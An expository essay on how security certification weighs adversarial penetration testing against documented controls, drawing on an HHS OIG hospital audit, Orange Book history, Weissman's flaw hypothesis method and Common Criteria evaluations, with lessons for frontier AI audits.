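# Adversarial testing and documented controls in security certification and frontier AI audits

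## What adversarial tests and control records can each show

Security certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a computer product or an organisation meets a security standard. Buyers use certificates because they can seldom inspect the product themselves. The evidence for a certificate comes mainly from testers who attack the system or from reviewers who check that its owner has documented the right safeguards. American military evaluators used teams of attackers in the 1970s, while much of today's commercial certification rests on records. Legislators and standards bodies now face the same choice of evidence as they write audit rules for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

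Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail as a hostile or careless user would. For a hospital's patient database, this could involve guessing passwords, sending malformed input through the appointments website, or tricking a nurse into typing her login into a fake page. One type is a penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer system to find exploitable flaws. According to *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), testers often attack real systems and data with the tools that real attackers use. In security, a red-team test is a simulated attack on a whole organisation, while in AI the phrase means a deliberate search for harmful or unintended behaviour in a model or its safeguards.

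A control is a safeguard or procedure that the hospital says it operates, such as reviewing the log of who opened which patient's file. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires American hospitals to have procedures for regularly reviewing audit logs, access reports and reports of security incidents (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Control documentation is the evidence the hospital offers that the control exists and operates. It can include the written policy, the logs themselves and perhaps a sheet that a supervisor signs each week after reading them.

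"Audit" is a looser term, which Brundage and colleagues use for a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to let others trust that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor could meet that definition by attacking the database or by reading the signature sheets. A compliance audit is narrower. It is an independent check that an organisation followed stated rules, which may be rules it wrote for itself.

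### One hospital, examined both ways

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has used both methods on the same hospital. *A Large Southeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* (HHS OIG, 2026) describes the audit of an unnamed hospital with more than 300 beds. The auditors read its policies, interviewed its officials and reviewed its network design, backups, incident response and disaster recovery. They also hired a contractor, BreakPoint Labs, to attack four of the hospital's internet-facing web applications and send its staff deceptive emails in August and September 2022.

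HHS OIG reported that the hospital had adopted the HITRUST Common Security Framework, a catalogue of controls against which an organisation can seek certification, but did not report that the hospital was certified. One of the HITRUST controls calls for strong authentication in addition to passwords when people connect over an outside network such as the internet.

The contractor sent 2,171 phishing emails, and the hospital blocked the last 500. The first 1,671 led 108 people to click on the link, and one of them entered a username and password on the fake page. The testers used those credentials to log in to an account management application that required only a password. There they could see the user's registered devices and options to add or remove devices and to turn multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) on or off. They changed nothing, in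 line with the rules of engagement they had agreed with the hospital. To HHS OIG's knowledge, the systems they broke into held no patient information, but an intruder could have used the account details to plan further attacks.

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but it proves less about how widespread the flaw is. The stolen login worked, regardless of the hospital's policies. HHS OIG did not treat one captured login as evidence of systemic failure, and it made no recommendation about phishing. Its finding concerned the missing second authentication factor on that one application.

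A failed attack supports a much weaker conclusion. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, a guide prepared for the US Naval Research Laboratory, contrasted penetration testing with functional testing, which confirms that the advertised security features behave as specified. A functional test of the hospital's login page would check that right passwords work and wrong ones do not. A penetration tester looks for a way in that appears in no specification, and because nobody has a list of these, the search has no natural end. Weissman therefore conceded that penetration testing cannot prove, or even demonstrate, that a system is flawless, but he said it can place a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an intruder would need. If a competent team fails to get in, a less skilled intruder will probably fail too, but the test gives little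 evidence about a more skilled one. His flaw hypothesis method, in which testers list suspected flaws and then check them, makes the search more orderly but does not remove this limit.

A vendor's software update introduced a flaw in one of the southeastern hospital's web applications. The application did not properly check the data that users typed into it, which left it open to an injection attack, where an attacker enters commands into an input field. The hospital ran vulnerability scans and commissioned third-party penetration tests, but it did not find the flaw before the update went live. HHS OIG cautioned that its own testing may not have disclosed every deficiency either.

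A failed attack is better evidence that defences work when the testers also see the defenders respond. HHS OIG's *A Small Southeastern Hospital Had Effective Cybersecurity Controls* reports that the hospital's defenders detected the simulated attacks and flagged them as suspicious, and the auditors made no recommendations. This is still evidence only about the attacks the testers ran.

Control records can show that a control was carried out, but not necessarily that it would catch an attacker. A signed sheet for the first week of March, for example, is fair evidence that a supervisor reviewed the access log that week. It is no evidence that the supervisor would have noticed an intruder using a nurse's stolen login, since the intruder's entries would look much like the nurse's own. The audited organisation also usually supplies the records, so the auditor has to trust it to some degree.

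An audit of records can also leave out most requirements. The Office for Civil Rights, the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA, met its legal duty to audit health-care organisations periodically. But those audits assessed only 8 of 180 requirements, according to HHS OIG's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*. Two of the eight concerned administrative safeguards under the Security Rule and none concerned physical or technical safeguards, so a hospital could have passed with an application protected only by a password.

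### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose that testers make 300 attempts of one kind to get into the patient database, and every attempt fails. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and p stays constant, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

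If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, 300 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

Suppose an auditor draws 25 log-review sheets at random and finds no exceptions (sheets that are missing, unsigned or late). The same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113, or about 11%, so the auditor still cannot rule out with 95% confidence that staff skipped one review in nine. If the true exception rate were 1%, a sample of 25 would contain no exceptions about 78% of the time.

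The formula is meant for a very large pile of sheets, but a weekly review produces only 52 a year. A sample of 25 is nearly half of them, so the bound is tighter. A clean sample rules out five or more missed reviews in the year, but there could still be four, or about 8%.

The phishing figures illustrate what a run of 300 can miss. The contractor captured one login from 1,671 delivered emails, and one was all it needed. That is a success rate of about 0.06%, though this is a rough estimate because it rests on a single event. At that rate, a tester who sent only 300 emails would have captured nothing about 84% of the time, and could then have correctly reported that the success rate was probably below 1%.

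The inference fails when the attacker adapts. The 300 failures sample one kind of attempt, say password guessing, and the bound applies only to further attempts of that kind. A real intruder who gets nowhere with passwords will call the help desk or wait for the next faulty software update. The 1% bound on password guessing still holds then, but it doesn't show whether the database is safe. Weissman pointed out that the vendor has to fix every flaw because the attacker has to find only one.

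An attacker can repeat the tested method many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 95%. A low success rate per attempt is therefore reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts, such as a lockout after five wrong passwords.

Defenders can also distort the calculation by changing the success rate during a test. The southeastern hospital blocked the last 500 phishing emails, which cut the chance of success to zero partway through the campaign. It would therefore be a mistake to treat all 2,171 emails as independent draws at one fixed rate. Tests of AI models raise other statistical problems because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary.

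The 11% bound on the review sheets is more reliable in one respect, because attackers can change tactics while past records stay the same, unless someone fills in missing sheets before the auditor arrives. But it is only a bound on how often staff skipped a review. Even an auditor who checked every sheet and found no exceptions would not learn whether the review catches intruders. The 1% and the 11% therefore measure different things, so the lower number does not make the first result stronger.

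### Three ways for testing to lose ground

Over time, certification can come to rely less on adversarial testing and more on records. This can happen in at least three ways, and a buyer may not be able to tell them apart, because in each case the certificate represents less testing than the buyer assumes.

A certification scheme may drop or weaken its own test. Suppose the body that certifies patient databases previously had its own testers attack them, but its next rulebook accepts a statement from the vendor instead. Anyone who compares the two editions can see what changed and when.

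Testing can also decline without any scheme dropping its test requirement, if a scheme that never required a test takes over the market. For example, hospitals may start asking their suppliers for a certificate based on control records. The older scheme still requires a demanding test, but fewer and fewer products undergo it. Evidence of this shift can be found in counts of certificates and the wording of purchase contracts.

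A test may also stay in the rules while its scope shrinks. Testers who once had three months and an ordinary employee's account might now get a week and a single web application, with the staff off limits, and the certificate would still refer to a penetration test. To notice the difference, a reader needs to know which systems the test covered, how long it lasted, what access the testers started with and what they had to leave alone. HHS OIG disclosed that its test of the southeastern hospital focused on four web applications, under rules the hospital had signed, so a reader can discount the result accordingly.

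These losses need different remedies. Restoring a deleted requirement will not bring back buyers who have moved to another certificate, and requiring "a penetration test" does not prevent a test with hardly any scope.

Regulators sometimes move towards testing. Cloud Security Alliance's *The HIPAA Security Rule Is About to Change* notes that HIPAA has required risk analysis for decades but has never explicitly required penetration testing. In January 2025 HHS proposed requiring a compliance audit and a penetration test, each at least once a year, and vulnerability scans every six months, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The new rule may take some time to arrive, if it comes at all. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* (2026) reported in July that HHS had moved the proposal to its long-term agenda, with final action expected in July 2027. The rulemaking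 was still pending in November, according to National Law Review's *Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* (2026).

### The case for using both

Reviewing documents and interviewing staff can provide evidence that an attack cannot safely or reliably provide. At the southeastern hospital, the attack phase covered four web applications over two months. By reading plans and interviewing staff, the auditors could also judge backups, disaster recovery and the continuity of patient care without disrupting a working hospital's systems. Records can also cover earlier periods, whereas a penetration test in September is a poor guide to whether staff reviewed the access logs in March. NIST (2008), in a bulletin on its guide to security assessment, presented technical testing and examination, which includes the review of documents and logs, as methods that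 an organisation might use in the same assessment.

Each kind of evidence also makes the other more useful. Weissman described penetration testing as part of the evidence about a system's security that also draws on the rest of that evidence, because testers study the specifications and design documents to work out where flaws might lie. At the hospital, the break-in showed that one application was weak, and the HITRUST control on authentication showed what it lacked. HHS OIG could then recommend that the hospital assess authentication across all its systems instead of only fixing that application.

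Checking repairs also takes both tests and records. The hospital agreed with all four of HHS OIG's recommendations and described what it had done or planned to do, but the auditors had not confirmed any of it when they published. HHS OIG's summary page listed all four as open and unimplemented, with an update due on 29 July 2026. Records can show that the hospital bought and installed a stronger login system, but another attempt with a stolen password would test more directly whether it works.

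A penetration test can itself become a control, however. An organisation may have a procedure of commissioning a test every year, documented by a contract and a dated report. An auditor who checks those papers establishes only that a test took place, as one did at the hospital that missed the injection flaw. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI auditing could devolve into a "checkbox exercise" without high quality standards, and this is one way that could happen. An AI developer could promise red-team tests in its safety policy and keep a complete file showing that they happened, but an auditor who checked only the file would not know what the testers had tried or whether they had succeeded.

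## 1967 to 1999: penetration teams and the Orange Book

Until the late 1960s, American defence agencies protected classified data on computers mainly by locking the computer in a vault. Jobs ran one batch at a time, and operators could clear the machine between batches. Time-sharing ended that arrangement by letting many people use one computer at once from distant terminals. Only the operating system, the software that runs the machine and allots its memory and files, kept their work separate.

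By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to handle its occasional classified missions on a mainframe that people without security clearance would also use. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* follows the attempts to meet such demands up to the end of the century. His account is informed but not detached, because he worked on the Airlift Command's problem and reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, the government's later standard for secure computers.

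### The Ware Report's plan for certification

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department on technology, studied the problem from 1967 to 1969 under the computer scientist Willis Ware. Its report, classified Confidential, came out in February 1970 and became known as the Ware Report. The task force thought the most serious software risk was probably incomplete design, meaning loopholes the designers had not foreseen. Operating systems were already too large to test under every possible set of conditions, and a clever attacker might search for the loopholes. According to Lipner, the task force concluded that no existing technology could protect classified information on a system open to uncleared users.

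The task force wanted every system to pass a certification before it handled classified data. The "responsible authority", the head of the department or agency that operated the system, would decide how extensively to test it. Technical experts acting for that official would inspect the system and carry out the tests.

Design certification would take place before and during construction. A team independent of the system's users, designers and maintainers would check that the hardware and software safeguards worked as intended, and would write the test procedures for later reviews. After the equipment was installed, the team would carry out installation certification, which also covered the communication lines, operating procedures and administration, since a safeguard that worked in the factory might be missing on site. The system would be recertified at intervals, and also after malfunctions,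 maintenance or changes.

Some of this was adversarial testing in the modern sense. For sensitive systems, the task force wanted some penetration attempts made without warning and some tests run by an external group. It also wanted an independent group to keep probing for weaknesses after the system went live. A test program with only an ordinary user's privileges would keep trying to break the safeguards from inside. If it succeeded, the system would withhold all information from its users until someone had assessed the fault.

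The plan also included many controls. A security officer would oversee each system, the computer would log every access to a classified file, and users would acknowledge receipt of classified data. But the certifiers were to test whether the safeguards worked, so a complete set of logs would not have been enough to pass.

The task force's proposal for measuring security was less convincing. It wanted certifiers to list every component that security depended on, estimate how likely each was to fail, and combine the estimates into a probability that the whole system would leak. It admitted that nobody could yet predict such failures in complex hardware and software. Nobody knew the leak rate of the existing manual procedures either, so there was no baseline for comparison. Component failure rates are also a poor guide to design loopholes, which work every time for anyone who finds them.

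The responsible authority would suffer if secrets leaked, so it had a reason to want severe tests. Researchers later compared this arrangement with the certification of payment devices. But the authority also wanted its new computer running, which is presumably why the task force kept the using agency out of design certification.

### DIAOLS and the Anderson panel

In 1971 and 1972, testers attacked DIAOLS, the Defense Intelligence Agency's online system, and remotely took control of its operating system, GECOS. An intruder who controls the operating system can get past any safeguard that depends on it, including the access rules and the audit log, so the agency's records might have looked normal after a real attack of the same kind. The test was good evidence that DIAOLS was insecure, but it did not show how to build a system that would resist later attacks.

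The Air Force convened a panel on that question in 1972. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science, was sponsoring security projects at the Electronic Systems Division, and his commanding officer pressed him to get expert support for them. James Anderson and Ted Glaser, both veterans of the Ware task force, led the panel, which met six times between February and September. The panel included members from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency, partly to give its conclusions the implied backing of the intelligence agencies.

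The Anderson panel based its recommendations on the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that must check every attempt to reach information against the security policy, protect itself from tampering, and be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely. Keeping it small addressed the Ware task force's worry about size. A team might be able to fully test a small core on which all the security depended, even though nobody could fully test a whole operating system.

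The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared systems was costing $100 million a year and laid out a research programme that would end in specifications for government purchases. Lipner finds it surprising that its report left out the commercial computer industry, which treated the government as one customer among many. Some senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and by 1976 funding for the main project, a redesign of the Multics operating system, had collapsed.

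In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Defense Department official, moved the department to a new strategy of publishing criteria and evaluating the products that vendors were already selling. Vendors disliked this less than having to build to government specifications. In 1981 the department set up a Computer Security Center inside the NSA to run the evaluations, with Schell as deputy director. It later became the National Computer Security Center.

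### How the flaw hypothesis method works

Weissman had published his flaw hypothesis method in 1973, and he later described it as the earliest and most widely used approach to penetration testing. Its four stages are generation, confirmation, generalisation and elimination. A flaw he reported in Honeywell's GCOS (formerly GECOS) can illustrate all four, although he did not trace it through the stages or connect it with the DIAOLS test.

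GCOS let a user freeze a session and resume it later. It saved an image of the frozen program, including the sensitive system data needed to restart it, in the user's own file space.

In flaw generation, the team first studies the design documents, then holds sessions in which everyone tries to attack the system on paper, and writes each suspicion on a one-page sheet. Weissman listed ten productive places to look, beginning with flaws already known from similar systems. Another was implicit sharing, where the system leaves its own data somewhere that users can reach. The suspend feature is an example, so a tester might record the suspicion that a user could edit the frozen image and restart the program with the system's own privileges.

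In flaw confirmation, the team finds out which suspected flaws are real. It ranks the sheets by how likely each flaw is and how much damage it could do, and notes how much work each would take to check. The team does most of its checking by reading code and documents, because live tests take time to write and can crash the machine. For the suspend feature, the team could read these to learn what the image contained and whether GCOS checked it before resuming the program. In a short live test, a tester could suspend a harmless program, alter the saved data, resume the program and see what it was now allowed to do.

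Weissman wanted testers to stop there rather than hunt for secret files. He told of a team in the early 1980s that had a week to reach a dummy file on a system its owners thought well protected. Within an hour the testers had found flaws and planted code that bypassed the access controls, but the code was off by a few bytes and set a printer running out of control. Agency staff watched while the testers fixed the code from another terminal. The agency was convinced and stopped the exercise, but Weissman thought testers in such contests wasted effort debugging a break-in when they could have been finding more flaws.

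Flaw generalisation means working out what kind of mistake produced a flaw and where else the designers might have made it. GCOS had put system data where a user could access it. IBM's OS/VS2 had a similar weakness, because it kept users' file passwords in a job queue that any user's program could read. Testers can also combine flaws that are harmless on their own, which Weissman called beading. In one attack, three minor faults let the testers overwrite protected system memory and gain control of the machine.

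In the last stage, flaw elimination, the team recommends repairing the flaw or containing it, for example by admitting only users with higher clearances. GCOS could have kept the restart data out of the user's files. Weissman wanted a full new round of penetration testing after repairs, to confirm that they worked and had introduced no new flaws.

For systems not built to resist attack, he expected four testers working for six months to write about 1,000 sheets, check the 400 most important and confirm between 50 and 100 flaws. Between one in eight and one in four of the checked suspicions would therefore be real, and the other 600 would go unchecked. Those would be less promising on average, but if only one in twenty was real, the system would still contain 30 flaws that the team had written down but not checked.

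These are the inventor's own estimates. Weissman also quoted a 1976 study in which other testers used the method on OS/VS2, a system some had expected to be hard to break. They found more than 20 weaknesses in under ten hours of work, and said that only the time available had limited the total. A count of confirmed flaws therefore depends on how much time the testers had as well as on the quality of the system.

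### The classes of the Orange Book

The Center published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in August 1983, and a revised version became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. Readers called it the Orange Book after the color of its cover. It ranked computer systems in classes from D, the lowest, to A1.

The classes differed in how thoroughly evaluators tested access control and which kind they required. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory control, every file has a label such as Secret and every user has a clearance, and the system blocks users whose clearance is too low, even if the owner wants them to read the file. Classes C1 and C2 required only discretionary control, while B1 and above also required mandatory control.

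The table summarises the testing in each class. The last column totals Lipner's yearly figures for completed evaluations, which include some repeat evaluations of new versions and a few databases and network components.

| Class | Title | Testing required | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | No test to pass | Not counted |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Features work as documented, with no obvious way around them | 1 |
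| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | As C1, plus a search for obvious flaws that expose users' resources, audit records or login data | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Analysis and testing of design documents, source code and object code to find flaws | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | Penetration testing, which must find the system relatively resistant | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | Penetration testing, which must find the system resistant and reveal no design flaws | 5 |
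| A1 | Verified Design | As B3, with a formal specification that can guide the penetration tests | 4 |

Weissman approved of requiring penetration tests only at B2 and above. Systems in the lower classes were meant to run behind locked doors among vetted staff, not to resist hostile users, so a penetration team would nearly always get in and the agency would learn little. At B2 and above, testers assumed the worst case, a hostile insider with a legitimate account who tries to exceed its privileges.

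The Orange Book's own wording drew a less sharp line between the classes. Testers who searched a C2 system for obvious flaws were thinking a little like attackers, and B1 teams that read source code for ways around the access rules were doing so more. The classes differed in what the system had to withstand, and a C2 product could pass with flaws that took a skilled person a week to find.

Even the higher classes did not guarantee a system without flaws. Weissman described the rule as requiring a penetration test that found no flaws, but he conceded that systems rated B2 or higher did have some. Vendors repaired them, or the official who approved the system for use accepted the risk. Evaluators shared the detailed findings only with the vendor, so the public saw only the class that a product had achieved.

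### Who tested, and for how long

The vendor first ran functional tests on its own security features and gave the evaluators the plans, procedures and results. The evaluators, who came from the government and federally funded research centres, then reran those tests. They also did the formal penetration tests at B2, B3 and A1, though Weissman expected a sensible vendor to attack its own product first. The people who decided whether a product passed therefore worked for the government, its prospective customer.

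The second part of the Orange Book set guidelines for the test teams by division, which is the letter in the class name.

| Division | Minimum team (computer science degrees or equivalent) | Attempts of the team's own design to defeat the safeguards | Elapsed time | Minimum time at the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Two people with bachelor's degrees | 5 | 1 to 3 months | 20 hours in total |
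| B | Two with bachelor's degrees and one with a master's | 15 | 2 to 4 months | 30 hours per tester |
| A | One with a bachelor's degree and two with master's | 25 | 3 to 6 months | 50 hours per tester |

Testers also had to know the flaw hypothesis method or an equivalent, have low-level programming experience, and complete the vendor's course on the system's internals. At least one tester in division B, and at least two in division A, had to have completed a security test on another system.

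On paper, even a C2 product faced five attempts to bypass its safeguards. That was modest by Weissman's standards. He recommended a team of about four working for no more than six months, or 24 person-months, because he thought tired testers found less after that. The smallest permitted team in division A needed to spend only 150 hours at the machine. His total includes months of reading, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a team could still meet the guideline with much less work than he advised.

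Penetration testing was hard to fit into a contract. When the Navy bought a custom-built system, it wanted the test done before it accepted delivery, so that the vendor would have to fix whatever the testers found. But the vendor could not price an open-ended search, and it might have to keep its staff waiting during the test. If the test came after acceptance, nobody had settled who would pay for the repairs. Weissman reported that recent projects had tested before acceptance when the government reimbursed the vendor's costs, and after acceptance when the price was fixed.

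### Why the scheme ended

The Center expected vendors to start at C2, move up to B1 and then build the strongly protected systems the military wanted. Its staff called B1 the "training wheels" for mandatory control. By 1990 the evaluators had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and three products had passed at B1. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above.

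Lipner attributes the shortage of products with the highest ratings mostly to weak demand from the government and other buyers. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation of a major vendor's product because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s, but stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy that Walker had founded.

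Vendors in the lower classes had other complaints. An early draft of the criteria had named real products as examples of each class, but the Center removed them before publication, so evaluators had to decide what phrases such as "named objects" covered. The draft had listed IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 RACF passed only at C1. People at the time attributed this to the lack of a safeguard against new files containing data left over from deleted ones. In 1988, a contributor to the Center's online forum for evaluators and vendors wrote that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant to security.

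The Orange Book required only limited design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more, saying they could not understand the products without it. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own engineers did not use. Government experts with access to the product ran the scheme at the time, well before commercial laboratories took over. The evaluators had a reasonable case, since a tester needs to know how a system is meant to work before looking for flaws in it. But a document written afterward for an evaluator is weak evidence of how the engineers built the product.

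Each certificate also applied only to a particular version. Below B2, a maintenance programme let vendors carry a rating over to new releases. No such programme existed at B2 and above when Weissman wrote, so each new release needed a new evaluation, including the penetration test. He thought testers could save much of that work by concentrating on what had changed, and reported that a B2 evaluation of Trusted Xenix had tried this successfully. Lipner gives no figures for how long evaluations took or what they cost, so it is hard to say how much these delays mattered compared with the lack of buyers.

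The government responded to the shortage of products with a campaign called "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The campaign seems to have worked. Most major vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and eventually it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system that had not passed.

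Of the 76 evaluations completed by 1998, 61 (80%) were in classes that did not require penetration testing. The Center kept the penetration test in B2, B3 and A1, but its purchasing campaign created demand for a class without one.

The final difficulty was that the Center accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes, and many adopted a shared European standard. A vendor that sold in both the United States and Europe might need two evaluations. Talks on a common scheme began in the early 1990s, and by 1999 the Common Criteria had replaced both the Orange Book and the European standard.

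### Whether testing was to blame

Penetration testing may have put vendors off. There were 28 evaluations at B1, where the scheme did not require it, and only six at B2, where it did. Penetration testing also came late in development, when a serious flaw could force changes to the specifications, the code and the documents that described them. Weissman wrote that high-security systems typically went through three rounds of specification, coding and testing before they were ready for evaluation.

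But along with a penetration test, B2 introduced requirements for vendors to structure the system differently, supply a formal model of its security policy and search for covert channels, which are hidden ways to pass information between users. Any of these could account for some of the drop. Lipner also notes that repeat evaluations make the growth in the B1 total look larger than it was.

The weak demand is harder to explain by testing. The few products that passed the penetration test did not sell well. If the test had been the main obstacle, they should have, because they would have had little competition. Only a descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014.

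Lipner puts much of the blame on mandatory control. Commercial customers did not want it, even at B1, which required no penetration test. Military users had trouble with it. In an experiment with secure email, the Naval Research Laboratory found a system based on the standard mandatory model almost unusable. The model kept classified information from flowing to users with lower clearances, and the system could do useful work only if some trusted programs were exempt, which undermined the mathematical guarantee that had made the model attractive.

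Lipner's explanation fits the sales record better than one based on testing, though he was close to the events and the missing cost figures leave some room for doubt. Testing probably made the strongest systems slower and more expensive to bring to market, but it does not explain why customers showed so little interest in those that were released.

The Orange Book offered no class that combined ordinary C2 features with a serious penetration test. A bank that wanted passwords, file permissions and audit logs that experts had tried to break would have had to buy mandatory access controls it had no use for. The scheme therefore never showed whether customers would pay for adversarial testing of a product they wanted.

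By the early 1990s, other governments were already treating security functions and depth of evaluation as separate choices. Under the European criteria, as Weissman described them, a product received a grade for each, and even the lowest evaluation grade required some testing for vulnerabilities.

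## 1990 to 2026: product certification by laboratories that vendors pay

The Common Criteria kept the European separation between what a product does and how closely evaluators examine it. A vendor picks functional requirements, such as encryption or audit logs, separately from assurance requirements, which set the depth of the examination. In principle, a bank could now ask for experts to attack a product that had only ordinary passwords and logs.

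Government evaluators tested products for the Orange Book, but under the Common Criteria a laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays does the testing. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) describe the same arrangement under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules (hardware or software that holds secret keys and encrypts data). They accept that there were good economic reasons to create a market in laboratories. But a vendor in such a market will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

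A government body read each laboratory's report before deciding whether to issue the certificate, and it could revoke the licence of a laboratory that did poor work. By 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. The threat of revocation may have deterred poor work, but laboratories with high standards were complaining that those standards had lost them business.

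In Europe the certifier can now also be a private body. TrustCB holds a licence from the Dutch digital infrastructure authority to issue certificates under the EU's current scheme. *Accreditation of ITSEFs for EUCC* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the technical competence requirements for laboratories in that scheme. Laboratories that meet them still depend on vendors for their income.

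### The steps of an evaluation

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes Common Criteria evaluation based on his work at one American laboratory, where he evaluated network and server products between 2019 and 2021. His account is therefore detailed but narrow, and he makes no claim about how common each problem is.

A vendor that wants to sell a firewall for American national security systems needs a Common Criteria certificate. The vendor first writes a security target, a document that lists which parts of the product the laboratory will examine and what security the vendor claims they provide. The laboratory evaluates only those claims. If the target assigns password checking to a company directory outside the firewall, the laboratory assumes that password checking works and does not test it.

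A narrow target can make a certificate nearly worthless to a buyer. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large study of Common Criteria certificates, describes a network camera whose certification report included the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never attacked the camera through its network interface.

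In the traditional form of the scheme, the vendor also picks an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7. Each level is a package of requirements for design documents, development practices, testing and vulnerability analysis, and the vendor can add individual requirements to it. In 2018, for example, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified an Infineon smart-card chip at "EAL 6 augmented", where the added requirement covered how the vendor deals with flaws found later. The certificate, BSI (2018), applies only to the chip design step and software library versions it lists.

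The evaluators next set up the firewall by following the vendor's instructions. Patel reports that steps are sometimes missing or out of order, and that a mistake can lead to a factory reset. Evaluators have the security target and a test plan to work from, but the customer's administrator may run the firewall for years without learning that a separate guide to the certified configuration exists.

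Then the evaluators test the claimed functions. They might find that the firewall supports nine combinations of encryption methods although the target lists twelve. Many tests are mildly adversarial, since the evaluator sends wrong passwords or broken credentials and checks that the firewall rejects them. The firewall should also reject them for the right reason, which is harder to prove. On an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows that the firewall closed the connection but not why.

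Testing is also less thorough where it is difficult. The evaluator can vary one setting at a time when the firewall receives a connection, because the evaluator controls the other end, but may have no way to control a connection that the firewall starts. Patel describes copying test tools onto the device to get around this. The laboratory may also be unable to cause some failures from outside, such as a fault in the source of random numbers. The vendor then supplies a modified version that can fail on command, so the laboratory tests a slightly different product from the one customers will receive.

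Vulnerability analysis follows the functional tests. The Common Criteria label it AVA_VAN and divide it into five levels. According to the definition in EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's database of legislation, the level indicates how much work evaluators did to determine whether an attacker could exploit flaws in the product. In American evaluations, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities that might affect the product, then tries to exploit the ones that look plausible. It assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. At level 5, the analysis is more methodical and the assumed attacker is much stronger.

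This resembles Weissman's flaw hypothesis method, except that his testers formed new suspicions by studying the design, while a laboratory at the lowest levels takes most of its suspicions from other people's published findings. Even that search can fail, because the laboratory will not look up the known flaws of an old encryption library if nobody has told it that the firewall contains one.

The laboratory records its findings in an evaluation technical report, which the certifying body reviews before issuing the certificate. Buyers can read the security target and a shorter certification report, but not the evaluation technical report, so they cannot see how hard the evaluators tried to break in. The certificate applies to only one version of the product. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep running software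 with a known hole until the certifier approves the update.

### How hard an attack has to be

No product can resist every attack, so evaluators need a way to decide which successful attacks should count against it. They rate each one for attack potential, using five factors:

- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the knowledge of the product's design that it requires
- the access to the product that it requires
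- the equipment it requires

Evaluators give points to each factor in an attack's difficulty and add them up. If an attack works and its total is below the threshold for the product's AVA_VAN level, the product fails. If a more demanding attack works, the product can still be certified with the flaw in it. Higher AVA_VAN levels have higher thresholds, so the product must withstand attacks that require more skill or resources.

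Because the points are added together, an attack that needs a rare microscope for one afternoon can score about the same as one that needs cheap tools and several months. An attack's total can also fall while the product stays the same, because once someone publishes the method, the next attacker needs less expertise and time.

The Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers typed their card PINs, had a flaw that would score very low. Murdoch and colleagues found that a criminal could cut a small hole in its case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted card details and PINs. The attacker needed almost no equipment and could learn where to cut by taking one terminal apart. The main difficulty was getting time alone with a terminal that a shop would go on using, but a dishonest employee could manage that. The terminal had a rear compartment with room to hide a recording device.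 With the PIN and card details, a criminal could make a copy of the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw money from cash machines that still relied on the stripe.

The terminal's protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for one category of product, already required it to detect a PIN-tapping device with high probability or to respond automatically in a way that kept the PIN safe. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the i3300, yet criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

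Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminals or get a copy of the certification report. No government certifier had taken part. APACS, which represented British banks, ran its own approval scheme and described the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", while vendors advertised them as certified. The case is therefore weak evidence about the full Common Criteria process, but better evidence about what can happen when a vendor picks the laboratory and nobody outside knows its name, since a regulator cannot withdraw the licence of a laboratory it cannot identify.

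### Certified parts in an insecure whole

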